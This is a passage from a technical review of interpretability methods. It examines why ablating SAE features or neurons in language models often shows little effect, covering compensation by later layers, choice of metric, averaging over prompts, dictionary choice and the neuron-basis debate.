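The most direct test is to hold later components at their normal outputs, as in the first example above. Rushing and Nanda used a version of this test to isolate the effect of normalization, letting only the final scale change.

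Holding all later components fixed works well for heads near the output, but it can mislead for features in earlier layers, which act mostly through other components. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Suppose a feature adds 0.2 logits directly and 1.8 through a later relay, and a counterweight returns 1.2 when the feature is gone:

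| Later components held at their normal outputs | Loss from ablating the feature |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| All | 0.2 |
| Only the counterweight | 2.0 |

Holding all later components fixed blocks those that pass on the feature's signal as well as those that compensate for its removal, so the measured loss shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 logits. Rushing and Nanda's formula would give $-0.8 - (-0.2) = -0.6$, which suggests that later layers made the damage worse, although the compensating components offset 1.2 logits of it. For such features, measuring the compensation requires holding only the suspected compensators fixed.

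One can look for later components that may offset the removed signal by recording each one's contribution before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did for layers. Repeating this with the feature at three quarters, half and a quarter of its normal activation would show whether a contribution changes steadily or only after the signal drops below some level. Taking the same measurements after ablating a matched random feature would show how much contributions vary after any edit of that size.

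Another approach is to remove the original components and search again for ones that matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this for whole circuits and includes the components that become important after the removal in its account of the task. In four models, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits it had found for distinguishing animate from inanimate things, then used the same method to look for replacements, but the best ones recovered almost none of the original performance. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

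Later layers might also write the removed signal into the residual stream again. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) guards against this by projecting a direction out at all 80 layers of a model. Derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction had little effect. The paper does not compare this with removing the direction at a single layer, so the result does not show how much the later layers would have restored. That comparison would be useful for an SAE feature. If removing its direction once leaves the answer intact but removing it at every later layer does not, later layers must be writing along that direction too.

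In Munigety's experiment on GPT-2 small, the two negative name movers are the obvious components to hold fixed. If removing the fifteen name features then lowered the logit difference much more than before, weaker opposition from these heads had offset part of the features' contribution in the original test.

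## Effects hidden by the measure or by averaging

An ablation can also weaken an answer without changing it. If a researcher records only which answer the model gives, the ablation seems to have no effect, even if the model holds no other copy of the information and later layers don't compensate. Averaging over prompts can also hide an effect, because a feature that matters a lot on a few prompts may look unimportant overall.

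### Small losses rarely change an answer

When a model chooses between two answers, an ablation changes its choice only if it lowers the logit difference by more than the original margin between the two answers. The share of answers that flip therefore depends on how many prompts have a margin smaller than this drop.

On the IOI task, few do. If the margins in GPT-2 small follow a normal distribution, Wang and colleagues' figures (a mean of 3.56, with the right name ahead on 99.3% of prompts) imply a standard deviation of about 1.45. An ablation that lowered every margin by the same amount would then have these effects:

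| Loss in logit difference | Share of the mean margin | Prompts with the right name ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.3% |
| 0.4 | 11% | 98.5% |
| 1 | 28% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 56% | 85.9% |
| 3 | 84% | 65.0% |

An ablation could remove more than a quarter of the mean margin yet change only about 3% of answers. Real margins may not be normally distributed, but the effect will be similar on any task that a model solves with large margins.

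The mean loss can also be misleading. A mean loss of 0.4 might be 0.4 on every prompt, or 6.4 on one prompt in sixteen and zero on the rest. In the second case, the model would fail on nearly all the affected prompts, and accuracy would drop to about 93%. Plotting each prompt's loss against its margin distinguishes the two cases without further ablations.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) ablates the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE, a small open model. In GPT-2 small, attention heads of this type steer the name movers away from the repeated name. After the ablation, the right name is still the most likely next token on nearly every prompt, but its lead over the repeated name collapses. Reporting only the top token would miss the heads' contribution, so the paper recommends reporting the logit difference too.

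### Accuracy, logit difference, log-probability and KL divergence

Each of the usual measures is blind to some changes. Suppose that only four tokens can follow "John gave a drink to", with logits of 3 for "Mary", 0 for "John", 2 for "the" and 0 for "her". Four different edits would have these effects:

| Edit | "Mary" ahead of "John" | "Mary" most likely of all | Change in logit difference | Change in log-probability of "Mary" | KL divergence |
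|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" falls by 0.5 | yes | yes | −0.5 | −0.19 | 0.03 |
| Both names fall by 2 | yes | no | 0 | −1.04 | 0.47 |
| "John" rises by 2 | yes | yes | −2 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| "the" and "her" swap logits | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

The first two columns are both called accuracy. Munigety counts a prompt as correct if the right name ranks above the wrong one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani, counts it only if the right name is the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. After the edit that lowers both names, the prompt counts as correct under the first definition but not the second.

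The logit difference suits claims about how a model chooses between two names, but it misses features that make names in general more likely. The log-probability of the right answer detects these features, though it barely changes when the model is very confident. If the right answer has a probability of 99%, lowering its logit by 1 reduces the log-probability by only 0.02, compared with 0.62 at 50%.

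KL divergence responds to every change in the next-token distribution, including changes that have nothing to do with the answer, such as the swap in the last row. A large divergence is therefore weak evidence that a feature affects the answer. But a tiny one is strong evidence of no effect, because it limits how much any probability can have changed:

$$|p_i - p_i'| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$$

At a single position in a single prompt, a divergence of 0.0002 means no token's probability changed by more than one percentage point. A low average across prompts or positions could still hide a few large changes.

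### How many prompts it takes

Accuracy is also a noisy measure. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ prompts correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{200}} \approx 0.0099$$

for 98% accuracy on 200 prompts, or about one percentage point. The 95% interval runs from roughly 95% to 99%. Even if all 200 answers stay the same, the ablation might still change about 1.5% of answers on prompts of the same kind.

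Comparing two ablations on the same prompts gives only weak evidence of a difference when the model fails on very few of them. Suppose the model fails on four of 200 prompts with the chosen features ablated and on none with random features ablated. If the two ablations were equally harmful, each failure would be as likely to occur under one as under the other, and all four would occur under the same ablation with a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 12.5\%$. It would take six failures, all under the same ablation, to bring this probability below 5%.

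A graded measure uses information from every prompt. Suppose ablating the chosen features lowers the measure by 0.1 logits more on average than ablating random ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. For 200 prompts, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.035$. The difference is nearly three standard errors from zero, even though a drop of 0.1 logits would change almost no answers.

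*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* compares the model's preference margins after targeted and random ablations, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size. The features under test should respond to ungrammatical sentences, so ablating them should not affect grammatical ones. To check this, the paper requires that the margins on grammatical sentences not differ significantly from the random control and also stay within a small threshold. The threshold is important because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference.

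### Fifteen features, many names

Munigety's experiment on GPT-2 small shows how accuracy and averaging can together hide an effect. Munigety took the model's 98.4% accuracy after fifteen ablations as a sign of redundancy, but each ablated feature is specific to one name, so most of them are irrelevant to any given prompt.

The single-feature results can explain the small average loss without appealing to redundancy. Munigety lists the first ten features, which cover ten of the 16 names. Removing one of these features lowers the logit difference by 0.30 (Eve) to 1.16 (Jane) on prompts where its name is the answer and has almost no effect on other prompts.

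If the 16 names are equally common, one can predict the average loss by adding up the ten single effects and dividing by 16:

$$\frac{0.60 + 0.30 + 0.52 + 0.56 + 0.97 + 0.64 + 1.16 + 0.34 + 0.41 + 1.01}{16} \approx 0.41$$

The measured loss was $3.71 - 3.32 = 0.39$. If the ten features were redundant with one another, ablating them together would have caused a larger loss than the sum of the losses from ablating each one alone, and there is no sign of this.

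The close match is partly luck. In a separate test, the same ten features had an average effect of 0.89 instead of 0.65, which would predict a joint loss of 0.56. Removing the last five features as well left the mean logit difference at 3.33, although the loss should have grown to about 0.6 if they had the same effect on five more names. Munigety does not list the names these features respond to. They may respond to names that the first ten already cover, or contribute little.

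The accuracy figures are even less informative. Munigety does not give the number of prompts, but one error in 64 would give the reported 98.4%. That error appears when the first feature is removed, and removing fourteen more adds none. This is unsurprising, since removing even the Jane feature would leave a typical "Jane" prompt with a logit difference of about 2.5. Accuracy would have stayed high whether or not the model had other copies of the names.

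Redundancy between these features and the rest of the model could still explain why a single feature accounts for only about 0.7 of the 3.7 logits. Testing this would require removing several features that support the same name.

Munigety's SAE contains some candidates for such a test. On eight names absent from the SAE's training prompts, three other features were the most active, and each responded to several names (one to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate). The original ranking missed these features because it was based on selectivity for a single training name.

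The wording of the prompts also affected the result. When Munigety reworded them ("it was John who handed a letter to"), the features still fired strongly, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the Sid feature, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. With only the new wording, Munigety would have found almost no effect for Sid, and averaging the two wordings would have hidden the difference between them.

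### Shared features and each prompt's own features

Researchers often want one list of features for a whole task, so they average the scores over many prompts or keep the features that rank highly on most of them. Both methods favor features that do the same thing on every prompt. In IOI, the answer changes from prompt to prompt, so the features that represent it tend to be left off the list.

Suppose there are 16 equally common names. One feature makes any name more likely and raises the log-probability of the right answer by 1 on every prompt. Each name also has its own feature, which raises it by 3 when that name is right:

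| Feature | Effect when "Mary" is right | Effect when another name is right | Average effect | Prompts where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in general | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 | 0.19 | 6% |

The general feature has the highest average score and is the only one that meets the requirement to matter on at least half of the prompts. Ablating it lowers the model's outputs for all the names together, so the right name stays ahead of the wrong one. Ranking features on a single "Mary" prompt would have put the "Mary" feature first.

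Li and Subramani found a contrast of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs at all 26 layers. For each of 1,000 IOI prompts, they scored the features with a version of integrated gradients and kept the top 10%. They then selected the 256 features that appeared in at least half of these lists. These shared features made up an average of 22% of each prompt's list.

They measure the importance of a shared set $S$ with a necessity score:

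$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{\text{acc}(S_{\text{random}}) - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\text{acc}(S)$ is the accuracy after zeroing the shared features, $\text{acc}(S_{\text{random}})$ is the accuracy after zeroing a random set of the same size, and $\text{acc}(\varnothing)$ is the normal accuracy. If a model normally gets 80% right, 76% without the random features and 40% without the shared ones, the score is $(76 - 40)/80 = 0.45$. A score near 0 means the shared features mattered about as much for accuracy as random ones.

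For IOI the score was near 0. Zeroing all 256 shared features left accuracy at 100% on 200 new prompts. But when Li and Subramani zeroed each prompt's own top features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats (natural-log units). A fall of 12 nats divides the probability by about 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

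This explanation fits their scoring method, which used the log-probability of the right name and so would give high scores to features that make names in general more likely. But the two ablations differ in more than the choice of features. A prompt's own list contained at least 1,070 features, more than four times as many as the shared set, and Li and Subramani do not report what removing that many random features would do. They also report accuracy for one ablation and log-probability for the other, so removing the shared features might have lowered the log-probability considerably without changing any answers.

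A fairer comparison would separately remove three sets of 256 features: the shared set, the highest-scoring features from the prompt's own list that are not in the shared set, and a random set of similarly active features. If removing the second set lowered the log-probability of the right name much more than removing either of the others, the template explanation would be well supported.

Shared features are sometimes important. Removing them reduced Gemma's accuracy to zero on two-digit addition and by 55% to 72% of its normal level on three multiple-choice tasks. One possible reason is that multiple-choice answers are always one of a few letters, so features that support a particular answer recur more often than in IOI.

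A low necessity score can also result from a floor effect, as in the sixth task. Gemma got only 51% of the true-or-false logic problems right, about the same as guessing, so no ablation could be expected to lower its accuracy much further. A score near 0 on this task is therefore not evidence about the features either way.

### When averages cancel

Averaging can reduce a feature's score to zero even when the feature affects every prompt. For example, a feature that favors whichever name comes first helps when the first name is the answer and hurts when the second one is. If its effect is +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half, the average effect is 0, but the average absolute effect is 2.

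Multiplying a feature's average activation by its average gradient can give the wrong sign. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a gradient of −1 on one prompt, and an activation of 1 and a gradient of 2 on another. The product of the averages is $2.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$, which predicts that zeroing the feature will lower the output. But the products on the individual prompts are −4 and 2, which average to −1 and predict that zeroing the feature will raise the output by 1 on average. The two estimates differ by the covariance of activation and gradient, which Guo and colleagues prove can be positive or negative. The scores that Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged over film reviews had a related problem, since their signs were probably mostly due to chance.

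Even a simple task like IOI may involve several mechanisms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and finds that the circuits cluster by sentence format. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. It uses seven versions of IOI, each with 600 prompts for finding the circuit and 200 for testing it. In all three models it studies, some pairs of versions have circuits that fail to explain the model's behaviour on each other's prompts.

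These two papers study connections between components, not SAE features, but the same problem could affect a list of features. If half of the prompts rely on one mechanism and half on another, averaging halves the scores of the features specific to each mechanism. A researcher can check for this by clustering the per-prompt rankings before averaging, then ablating each cluster's top features on the prompts in that cluster.

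A feature that turns up in several independent searches may still not matter. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for translation features in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 in four settings and found 22 that appeared in all four. Only one feature in each model consistently improved translation when amplified and worsened it when ablated. For most of the others, ablation changed the quality score (chrF++, on a scale of 0 to 100) by less than one point.

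That criterion may be too strict for a claim about necessity. Ablating one rejected feature lowered the score by 8 to 15 points, depending on the setting. The paper rejected it because amplifying it also lowered the score slightly, but a feature could be necessary at its normal strength even if amplifying it doesn't help. Alternatively, removing this feature could damage the model generally, which a test on unrelated text would reveal.

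### No effect on which task?

An ablation that doesn't affect one task may greatly affect another. Language-specific features are a good example because researchers have tested them with several measures.

In *LangFIR* (2026), removing the directions of the top two features for a language at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised the prediction loss substantially on text in that language but hardly at all on text in other languages. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' results for French. For English, however, the loss barely changed at most layers. The paper suggests that information about English is spread over many features, so removing two of them has little effect.

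Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, compared text prediction with performance on a task. They found 540 features in Llama-3.2-1B that fire mostly on one language. To suppress a feature, they subtracted a fifth of its maximum activation at every token rather than setting it to zero. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on other languages.

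They then tested the model on XWinograd, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, with two options each. Suppressing the features in layers 3 to 13 had what they call a negligible effect. These are the scores for each language when they suppressed its own features, in percent:

| Language | Normal | Suppressed in layers 3–13 | Suppressed in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.3 | 80.8 | 52.0 |
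| French | 65.1 | 60.2 | 65.1 |
| Japanese | 60.0 | 61.2 | 51.7 |
| Portuguese | 66.2 | 60.5 | 51.7 |
| Russian | 59.7 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| Chinese | 63.9 | 63.7 | 53.0 |

Suppressing a language's own features in the middle layers changed the score by about a point or less for four of the six languages, but the French and Portuguese scores fell by 4.8 and 5.7 points. Andrylie and colleagues also tested each language with the other languages' features suppressed, and these two falls are the largest of all 36 combinations. If it made no difference which language's features were suppressed, the chance that the two largest falls would both involve a language's own features would be 1 in 42.

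The test is too small to be conclusive. The percentages are consistent with 83 French questions and 263 Portuguese ones, which would give standard errors of about 5 and 3 points. The drop in the French score would then be only four questions, and it disappears when the features are suppressed in every layer. Suppressing Chinese features raised the Russian score by 4.5 points, so unrelated edits can cause changes nearly as large. "Negligible" fairly describes most of the table, but for Portuguese the experiment can neither establish an effect nor rule one out. Counting how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right would make better use of the same data.

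Suppressing features in every layer lowered most scores to near chance (50%). This is poor evidence that the features are language-specific, because suppressing one language's features also lowered scores in other languages. For example, suppressing the Japanese features reduced the English score to 51.7%.

Prediction might suffer while XWinograd scores stay the same because both options in a question are in the same language. If the edit makes all French words less likely, it lowers the probability of both options and leaves the choice between them unchanged, like the edit in the four-token example that lowered both names. A measure of how well the model predicts French text would show the full loss.

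*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports an even sharper contrast. Suppressing a single French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French, but it could still understand the language, and its results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, held up. The paper concludes that understanding French and tending to write it depend on different mechanisms. A researcher who tested only comprehension would have missed the feature's effect.

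## Whether SAE features are the model's own units

All the explanations so far rely on the assumption that an SAE feature is one of the model's own units. SAEs are usually trained to reconstruct activations without regard to how later layers use them. A feature might therefore be a convenient description of the model's activity without being a quantity the model computes with. If so, a null result may be due to the SAE's set of features rather than to how the model works.

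### Describing an activation and computing with it

For the purposes of ablation, a feature is a unit of the model if some later component responds to its value. That component's response should change when the feature's value changes, and stay the same when the rest of the vector changes but the value does not. An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly even if its features fail this test.

Suppose the activation vector is $(3, 0)$, and a later component reads only the first coordinate and switches on when it exceeds 1. Two dictionaries describe the vector without any error:

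| Dictionary | Active features | First coordinate after zeroing one feature | Later component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(1, 0)$ with activation 3 | 0 | off |
| B | $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, each with activation 1.875 | 1.5 | on |

The model stores one number, which dictionary B splits between two features. A researcher using B would find that each feature seems to do nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the model stores the information twice. Training for sparsity does not always prevent this split. If B's two directions usually occur separately in ordinary text, B can represent most inputs with one feature where A would need two, so an SAE would tend to learn B even though the model uses the first coordinate.

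### The same model with different dictionaries

If SAE features were simply the model's own units, the choice of SAE should matter little. The single-word features (such as one for "triangle") that Cho and colleagues ablated are a good test of this, because it is easy to tell when two SAEs have a feature for the same word. In the 178 of 208 layers mentioned earlier, ablating the word's feature lowered its logit significantly more than matched controls did.

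The last column below gives what they call recovery, the share of features whose word stays within about twice its old rank. They measured the rank with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, as if the model ended there:

| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in the word's final logit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
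| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

Most of these effects are real but tiny. A change of 0.002 logits alters the odds of a word by 0.2%. The features also fire when the word has just occurred, so the measured logit is for "triangle" following "triangle", which is seldom the right continuation. In the terms used here, the results show a partial contribution, though Cho and colleagues call them evidence of necessity.

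"Recovery" is a misleading name, because an ablation can count as recovered without the model restoring anything. The logit lens reads the edited layer before any later layer has run, which rules out self-repair. The random controls also counted as recovered at least 99.96% of the time. The Llama features, which Cho and colleagues describe as locally redundant, actually had the largest median effect on the final logits, over 100 times that of the Gemma Scope features in Gemma-2-2B.

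The difference between families may also come from the models. The abstract describes a contrast "on the same base model", but Cho and colleagues ran Llama Scope only on the two 8-billion-parameter models and the other families only on smaller models or Gemma-2-9B. Gemma and GPT-2 use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits, while Llama-3.1-8B has a separate matrix for each. This could matter a great deal because Cho and colleagues selected features whose directions matched the input matrix, then measured recovery with the output matrix. In Gemma, this selects features that directly raise the measured score. In Llama, the selected features may not raise it, so the rank could stay the same even without redundancy. Selecting Llama features by their match to the output matrix would test this explanation.

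Comparisons within one model are more informative. For 627 pairs of features from the two Gemma models, matched by word and layer, recovery was nearly the same with BatchTopK and Gemma Scope (67.5% and 65.6%). But removing a BatchTopK feature lowered the word's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for a Gemma Scope feature. In a separate comparison of 142 matched words at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, which varied the activation function but not the dictionary size, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK features (311 places against 200). Since Gemma Scope also uses JumpReLU, the activation function alone cannot explain why its features had smaller effects than BatchTopK's.

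Cho and colleagues also varied how many features a TopK SAE may use at once, again at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Features active per token ($k$) | Mean change in the word's logit | Change × $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.152 | −3.8 |
| 50 | −0.094 | −4.7 |
| 75 | −0.060 | −4.5 |
| 100 | −0.036 | −3.6 |

The average effect of an ablation varies fourfold across the rows, even though the model and layer are the same in each. The product in the last column is roughly constant, as expected if the SAE divided the same signal among more features as $k$ increased. But this is not the whole explanation, because JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend when the average number of active features rose from 14 to 95, and $k$ explains very little of the variation between individual TopK features (a rank correlation of 0.08).

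### What this means for claims based on one SAE

A small effect under one SAE shows only that this SAE's feature contributes little. A feature with the same label in another SAE might carry much more of the signal. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the "al" feature lowered the logit of "al" by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. One reason may be that the two features represent different things, since Gemma Scope's is automatically labeled "the word et" and BatchTopK's is labeled "et al. citation abbreviation".

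The choice of dictionary matters more for some words than for others. Cho and colleagues counted how many later layers each ablation disrupted, and checked whether the two families agreed to within two layers. The families agreed for 93% of pairs involving code and mathematical terms, but only 29% of pairs involving function words. Checking a result with a second dictionary is therefore more important for function words than for code or mathematical terms.

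Even a large effect does not show that the feature is one of the model's own units, because any direction close to a word's output vector will affect that word's logit. To check for this, Cho and colleagues ablated the other features whose directions came closest to each word's embedding. With Llama Scope at layer 1, ablating one of these lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-word features, although most were much less closely aligned with the embedding. The single-word features had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested, so alignment doesn't explain the whole effect. But at layer 1, ablating a neighbouring feature with a different meaning produced more than two thirds of the effect on average.

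Cho and colleagues recommend repeating an ablation whenever one switches SAE families. One could also remove something that does not depend on any dictionary, such as the difference between the average activations on prompts with and without the word. If removing this difference has a large effect while ablating each individual feature has a small one, the dictionaries have probably split something that the model uses as a whole.

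### Supervised and random dictionaries

An earlier approach was to build a dictionary from known variables and see whether SAEs could match it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The task has three obvious variables: the right name, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. For each value of each variable, they took an attention head's average output on prompts with that value and subtracted its average over all prompts:

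$$u_{\text{answer = Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer = Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

They then approximated the head's output on any prompt as the overall average plus three of these vectors, one for each variable. To test whether the model needs what such a dictionary captures, they replaced each output with the overall average plus the reconstruction error. This removes everything in the dictionary and keeps everything it missed. If the error contains nothing useful for the task, the damage should be as great as from replacing the output with its average:

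$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|m_{\text{error}} - m_{\text{mean}}|}{|m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{mean}}|}$$

where each $m$ is an average logit difference. With a normal value of 3.3, a mean-ablated value of 0.3 and a value of 0.9 when only the error is left, the score would be $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$. The remaining 0.2 is the share of the effect that the model can still get from the error.

Makelov and colleagues found that newer SAE designs, such as TopK, were competitive with the supervised dictionaries at changing what the model does. This is good evidence that SAEs can find features that are useful for editing real variables. However, they claim parity in editing only for some SAEs trained on IOI prompts, and most researchers use dictionaries trained on general text. They also found that SAEs tended to split what looks like a single concept into many features, which would weaken the effect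 of ablating any one of them.

Supervised dictionaries depend on choosing the right variables. Years of work on attention heads had already identified them for IOI, but for most behaviours nobody knows what they are. Researchers can always use a random dictionary as a comparison instead. *Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) compared trained SAEs with SAEs that had some parts fixed at random, and the partly random ones did about as well at causal editing.

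Geometry helps explain that result. Among $N$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the one closest to any given direction has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{2\ln N / d}$ with it. With 16,384 features and the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, this is 0.09. A single random feature therefore carries almost no information about a given variable, but a group of random features can still combine into a useful edit. So if editing groups of a dictionary's features works, that is only weak evidence that the features are the model's own units. Ablating one feature at a time is a better test, because a dictionary of random directions should do poorly on it.

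### Does stability show that features are real?

Defenders of SAEs can point to features that different dictionaries share. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found features that remain stable across dictionary sizes and training data. Some pairs of dictionaries also have matching features for code and mathematical terms. If features were accidents of training, there would be no reason to expect separate runs to produce the same ones.

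Two 2025 papers cited by Cho and colleagues, *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* and *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, suggest that this agreement is limited. These papers and the evidence of agreement can both be right if dictionaries share some features and differ in the rest.

Stability is still evidence about the activations, not about how the model uses them. Principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, are nearly the same for any large sample of text, but few researchers would call each of them a unit of computation. A useful test would compare the effects of stable features with those of unstable features that fire as often and as strongly. If the stable features have larger effects, researchers could restrict ablation tests to them, and the dictionary would be a less likely explanation for a null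 result. Otherwise, stability doesn't help identify what the model computes with.

### The return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued for going back to neurons. Each neuron in the MLP layers of most current models computes one number from the activation vector $x$ that enters the layer, and adds a multiple of a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream:

$$h = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = h\,w$$

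Here $g$ and $u$ are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for most negative inputs. When $g \cdot x$ is positive and $u \cdot x$ is negative, the neuron subtracts $w$ instead of adding it. Researchers call these two signs the neuron's poles and often interpret them separately.

The best argument for neurons is that finding them doesn't require training a second network. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, have a definite role in the computation. Using neurons also introduces no reconstruction error, and the effect of ablating one doesn't depend on the choice of $k$ or SAE family.

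The traditional objection to treating neurons as the model's units is that they are polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for this. The circuit that researchers first presented as superposition came from an image model, where a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later part of the network uses the combination, so the network was not storing cars in those neurons. Cammarata also argues that many neurons that look polysemantic have grown from one meaning into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

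In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), lists three findings that would have shown that neurons are the wrong unit: that single neurons rarely have an identifiable role, that each one fires strongly on too wide a range of inputs for any short description, or that descriptions cannot predict when and how strongly a neuron fires. The paper tests all three on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks (the "experts").

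Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random passages with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was ablated, substituting activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that this method could at most repair. This last test is the most relevant here because it checks whether a description captures what the rest of the model gets from the neuron.

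If about 92% of activations have little effect even together, as the sparsity result suggests, ablating a neuron at an arbitrary token will usually change nothing. As with SAE features, researchers therefore need to check that the neuron was strongly active where they ablated it.

### How many neurons does a token need?

A reply soon questioned how general the sparsity was. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The share falls with size in all four families of dense models (those that use all their MLP neurons for every token), but the number rises:

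| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token, but they covered only one layer and left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues never switched off the shared expert, an MLP block that processes every token. Including the shared expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

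This evidence makes it less likely that one neuron, or a handful, will determine an answer. It doesn't show that individual neurons are hard to interpret, since a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could have a clear function.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as polysemantic. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, take the established view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context, so researchers need a dictionary to separate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the same output, "John", in two unrelated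 contexts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

Whether the neuron counts as one unit or two depends on the question. On a single prompt it has one use, and ablating it tests that use. But ablating it would affect both facts across the model in general, so the effect would not be specific to either. A dictionary could in principle separate the two uses.

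The case for dictionaries also does not depend on whether neurons are polysemantic. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can respond to several concepts without superposition, for example if the model's features are perpendicular to one another but not aligned with the neurons. Conversely, even neurons that each responded to only one concept would have to share the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, each with its own output direction, but its residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so a later component that reads one direction will pick up a little from many neurons. Turner and colleagues describe a similar problem for SAE features, where even a perfect dictionary would leave some connections between features that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

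An account in terms of neurons would also leave out the attention heads, and so miss most of the mechanism in IOI, where mostly heads find and copy the name. Evidence from older networks is less favourable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained the image model AlexNet better than its neurons did. Cammarata would probably blame AlexNet's architecture, since in a similar case, the image model InceptionV1, improving the architecture made nearly all the neurons in the last layer interpretable.

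### Does distributed computation explain the null results?

Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable. They did not use an SAE, so one might conclude that so many ablations do nothing because of how the model computes, not because of the dictionary.

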